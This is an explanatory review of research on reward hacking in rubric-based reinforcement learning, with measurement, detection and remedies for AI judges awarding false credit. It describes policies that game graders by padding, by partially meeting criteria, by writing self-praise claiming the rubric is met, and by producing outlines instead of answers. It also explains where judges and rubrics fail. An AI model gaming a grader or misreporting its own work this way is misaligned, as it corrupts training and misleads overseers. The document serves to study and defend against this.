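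Giving partial credit for honest reports of unfinished work reduces an agent's incentive to claim success falsely. Suppose an honest report earns 0.4, and a false claim of success earns 1 if the grader misses it and 0 otherwise. Lying then has the higher expected reward only if the grader misses more than 40% of false claims. If a false claim scores −1 when caught, that threshold rises to 70%. The rubric should give fewer points for reporting a missing part than for completing it, or the agent could gain by leaving work undone and saying so.

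*RUBAS* gives a fixed score of −0.5 to runs that hit the length limit before finishing. The scale runs from −1, for meeting no criteria, to 1, for meeting all of them, so −0.5 equals the rubric score for meeting a quarter of the criteria by weight. An agent that stops in time and reports what is missing gets its ordinary rubric score, which is higher than −0.5 if it has met more than a quarter. Loye and colleagues didn't measure whether their agents became more candid about unfinished work, but they did test for hallucination in tool use. Qwen3-8B's score on that test, where higher is better, rose from 33.6 to 61.6 with the rubric and to 53.5 with the simple rule.

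## How training exploits partial credit and how to detect it

A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary outputs can make many on the outputs of a policy trained against it. Training reinforces whatever earns points, so if a short phrase earns as much as a full derivation, the policy will learn to write the phrase. Researchers call this reward hacking. Partial credit creates many opportunities for it, because every criterion in a rubric is a separate chance to earn undeserved points.

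### Measuring false credit during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward was the share of the rubric's weight that an AI judge credited. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used the more accurate and more expensive gpt-oss-120b.

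Every 25 training steps, three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the policy's answers to 300 test questions using the same rubrics. Their marks had no effect on training. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at this check but not at the one before:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

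Suppose the supplier agent earns 6 new points for comparing costs in one currency and 4 for checking delivery times. If all three stronger judges reject the 6 points and accept the 4, the exploitation rate is 60%.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the stronger judges before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
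| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria. By the end of training, all three rejected about two thirds of the new credit it gave. The true share of undeserved credit is probably higher, since this figure counts only criteria that all three rejected. A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be during training.

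The exploitation rate can also rise without any exploitation. Suppose a policy gains 60 new credits through real improvement and 40 through the judge's random errors, so the rate is 40%. If the real gains then fall to 20 and the errors continue, the rate rises to 67%. But random errors come and go, so they wouldn't keep raising the total score. With GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score kept climbing while the stronger judges' score levelled off, which points to real exploitation.

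HealthBench, an outside test, showed the same pattern. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.316. Versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote better answers, but with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points.

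### Credit for half a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of false credit and had AI models sort them by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if it were in the answer. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

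All three can happen in the supplier task. The criterion "Compares both suppliers' full costs in one currency" has two parts, and a judge might give the agent full credit for including delivery costs, even though it never converted the euros. A judge might also see that the agent recommended supplier B and infer that it converted the prices. Or it might credit the agent with using the right exchange rate just because it mentioned exchange rates.

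The most common failure, at 32.9% of cases, involved a criterion that required two things and an answer that provided only one. The judges' grading prompt already included a clear instruction to mark a criterion as met only if every part was met, so instructions alone aren't enough. Splitting the criterion into separate questions about delivery and currency works better in principle, and the overseer can cap the score when neither half is worth anything alone.

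GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. An overseer can therefore write test answers for each of the three failures before training starts and expect those tests to stay relevant throughout.

### Why a better judge did not solve the problem

Even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the medical policy learned to write answers that were worse in most respects. The three stronger judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

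| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded inclusion. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Padding a report with true claims raises its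 precision score, but under these rubrics even false claims could raise the score, because few criteria penalised them. A judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would still reward these answers.

Part of the disagreement comes from the judges' instructions, though. The prompt for judging without the rubric asked for a conciseness rating and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions were bound to lower the scores of long answers. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain by the instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test their own explanation directly, which would have meant training a policy on rubrics that give errors more weight.

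Overall quality dropped less with the better judge, gpt-oss-120b, than with GPT-4o-mini. The drop was 0.95 points versus 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 versus 1.65 in science.

### Awards that remain after the content is gone

One way to test whether a judge is responding to the required content is to delete that content and grade the answer again. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) did this with 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each answer, removing everything the criterion required from one and only some generic statements from the other.

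| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's award rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. Some of the remaining awards may be legitimate if GPT-5.5 left traces of the content behind, but it would have had to do so very often to explain so many awards.

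Fan and Yoon give the example of a heart patient who asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required a question about where the patient lived. The answer contained only a statement that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gave it the credit anyway. With GRPO, one such award can make training reinforce an answer it should have discouraged.

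Their remedy has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present (coverage), and whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up (support). The criterion's credit is the lowest of these:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Suppose a supplier report states that all costs are in one currency but shows no conversion. A judge that accepts the statement without checking it might score the report 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.2 for coverage and 0.1 for support. The average is 0.4, but the minimum is 0.1. Scoring coverage alone wouldn't be enough either, since a report that wrongly gives A's total as $50,000 still contains a total.

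The same judge gives all three scores, so if it mistakenly counts missing content as present in one, it may do so in the others. As a separate check, Fan and Yoon had a small model answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer. The policy received a higher reward when the small model could find the facts in that answer. They also reworded unclear criteria during training and gave more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often failed.

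On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts, the full method beat plain GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points with three small models. It beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. In separate tests with one model family, removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.2 points on hard HealthBench questions and 2.6 points on questions about dental X-rays. Freezing the rubrics' wording and weights lowered them by 3.2 and 4.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

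### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can also learn to write that it has done the work. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a baseline model. The model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had been shown the rubric and told to maximise the score. It then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B, which returned only "true" or "false" for each criterion. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it earned full marks for an answer in which it wrote that it had presented one, that the answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric.

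After 600 training steps, a search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, but told it to ignore claims of correctness and to quote the text that earned each award for content.

| How the 4,096 answers were graded | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.83 |
| Flagged answers regraded | 0.42 |
| Awards with missing or empty quotations also removed | 0.40 |

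The same model could evidently recognise most of the false credit once it had better instructions. The new prompt added both a warning and a requirement to quote, so it is unclear how much each contributed. There were no human grades to check 0.42 against. It could be too low if the stricter prompt rejected some good work, or too high because the unflagged answers kept their original scores.

False credit also prevented the rubric from ranking some answers. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers to a question earned full marks, so only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could differ between them.

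The problem persisted in a second run without the instruction to maximise the score, where the policy began to write outlines in place of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote a list of things to do, such as "Provide a quantitative example", and earned 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered that run's average from 0.68 to 0.36. When the policy instead learned by matching the larger model's word probabilities on its own drafts, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of its answers after 600 steps of rubric training. It therefore makes sense to search any example answers for remarks addressed to a grader before starting reinforcement learning.

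### Dropping criteria at random

The remedy that adds the least compute is to leave part of the rubric out of the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria for each question at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to every output in a group, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so this adds no compute.

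A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only when that criterion is in use. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, an output that leads its group on one criterion loses that lead half the time, while an output that leads on six loses all six leads less than 2% of the time (0.5^6 ≈ 0.016). Duplicate criteria weaken the effect, since two criteria that reward the same thing are both dropped only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together fixes this and improved the results further.

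Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check the policy on separate tests. The table shows Sonnet's scores for their largest policy, with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score in training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
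| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science test, it saved 7 points late in training, whereas stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have saved 17. The best of many noisy checks looks better than it is, but not by that much. On the medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. A method that gave more weight to criteria on which outputs differed did worse still. An overseer who tries dropping criteria should probably never drop one that triggers a cap, so that a dangerous fault is always penalized.

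### Attacking the rubric before training

An overseer can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before training exploits them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places France in Asia would pass. A second model confirms that the fault is serious, and a third revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

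The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best rival method. They had hardly any more criteria than before. When the attacker only described possible weaknesses instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models, though often by a small margin. The researchers didn't measure how often the models exploited the rubrics, so the evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking is indirect.

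A severe test of a rubric is a task whose only good answer is that the evidence is insufficient. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes 169 such tasks, plus 48 answerable ones to catch rubrics that reward refusing too readily. One task demanded an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the supplied evidence included no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

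An attacking model tried to exploit rubrics written by eleven models, including itself, on 150 of the tasks. An attack succeeded if the answer broke the task's written limits on what the evidence supports but still scored at least as high as the honest answer. Success rates ranged from 8% against rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% against those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for difficulty, they ranged from 36% to 98%, but no attack succeeded against rubrics written directly from the tasks' limits, so good rubrics for these tasks are possible.

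These percentages depend heavily on which model checks whether an answer broke the limits. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. An overseer can use the test to compare rubrics under one checker, but the rate isn't a fixed property of a rubric.

Whether a rubric can be exploited also varies from draft to draft. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and for 27 of those tasks, some drafts were exploitable and others were not. The overseer should therefore test the exact rubric that training will use, and could generate several drafts and keep one that passes. In the supplier task, the test would be to remove A's quotation and check that "the evidence doesn't show which is cheaper" scores higher than an invented total.

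| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote evidence for each award | Longer judge replies and a simple program to check them | Large effect when regrading finished answers | No test of training with it |
| Lowest of three scores | More scores for each criterion | Small gains in training | One judge gives all three scores |
| Drop criteria at random | None | Slower decline on two tests | The decline continues |
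| Repair rubrics | Repeated model calls for each rubric, once | Better training results in most comparisons | Misses faults that the attacker doesn't think of |
| Test on impossible tasks | Writing the tasks and the limits on their answers | Exposes weak rubrics | No training results; depends on the checker |

Quoted evidence and split criteria are the best place to start because they target the most common kinds of false credit and take little effort. Dropout is worth adding because it takes no extra effort. Repair makes most sense when a rubric will score thousands of outputs. Even with all of these, a rubric still needs criteria that penalise false claims and padding.

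### What to monitor and when to stop

Exploitation can start at very different points in training, so a single early check may find nothing and a single check at the end comes too late. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a known shortcut, such as self-praise or certain words, to separate deserved reward from undeserved. They dated the start of exploitation to the point where the undeserved reward had grown and the shortcut had become common among high-scoring outputs. Exploitation started between steps 68 and 478 in six runs and did not appear in two others.

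Regular checks with a stronger judge are affordable. Suppose training grades 1,000 outputs per step, and every 20 steps the overseer checks 300 outputs with a judge that costs 20 times as much per output. Each check costs as much as 6,000 ordinary grades, while training uses 20,000 over the same 20 steps, so checking adds 30% to the grading cost. Checking 100 outputs instead adds 10%. The stronger judge's scores must stay out of the reward, or the policy will learn to exploit that judge too.

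Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy learned what the rubrics rewarded. The signal tracked the stronger judges' score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. The signal can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't mention, so it doesn't replace a comparison without the rubric.

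At each check, an overseer should save a copy of the policy and measure the following on the same held-out questions.

| What to measure | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the training judge and a stronger judge | The first rises while the second is flat or falling; a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter | Stop after three checks without a new best from the stronger judge |
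| Exploitation rate | It climbs over several checks | Read the rejected awards, then fix the judge's prompt or split the criteria |
| Preference between the policy and the original model, judged without the rubric | The original starts to win | Stop, even if both rubric scores are rising, and revise the rubric |
| Groups in which every output gets full marks | Their share grows | Regrade a sample with quoted evidence; if the marks hold up, move to harder tasks |
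| Length and number of false claims | Both grow faster than the stronger judge's score | Add penalties for errors and padding |
| Wording of the highest-scoring outputs | Self-praise, outlines, repeated templates or less variety | Pause at once if empty outputs earn full marks |

Training shouldn't stop after one bad check, because the score may recover. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judges' score was 0.379 at step 250, 0.369 at step 300, 0.379 at step 350 and 0.360 at step 450. Waiting for three checks uses some extra computing time but doesn't reduce quality, because the overseer can go back to the best saved copy. The overseer should then test that copy on new questions, since its high score may be partly luck. The training judge's score doesn't help decide when to stop, because it peaked at or near the end in all four of the main runs.
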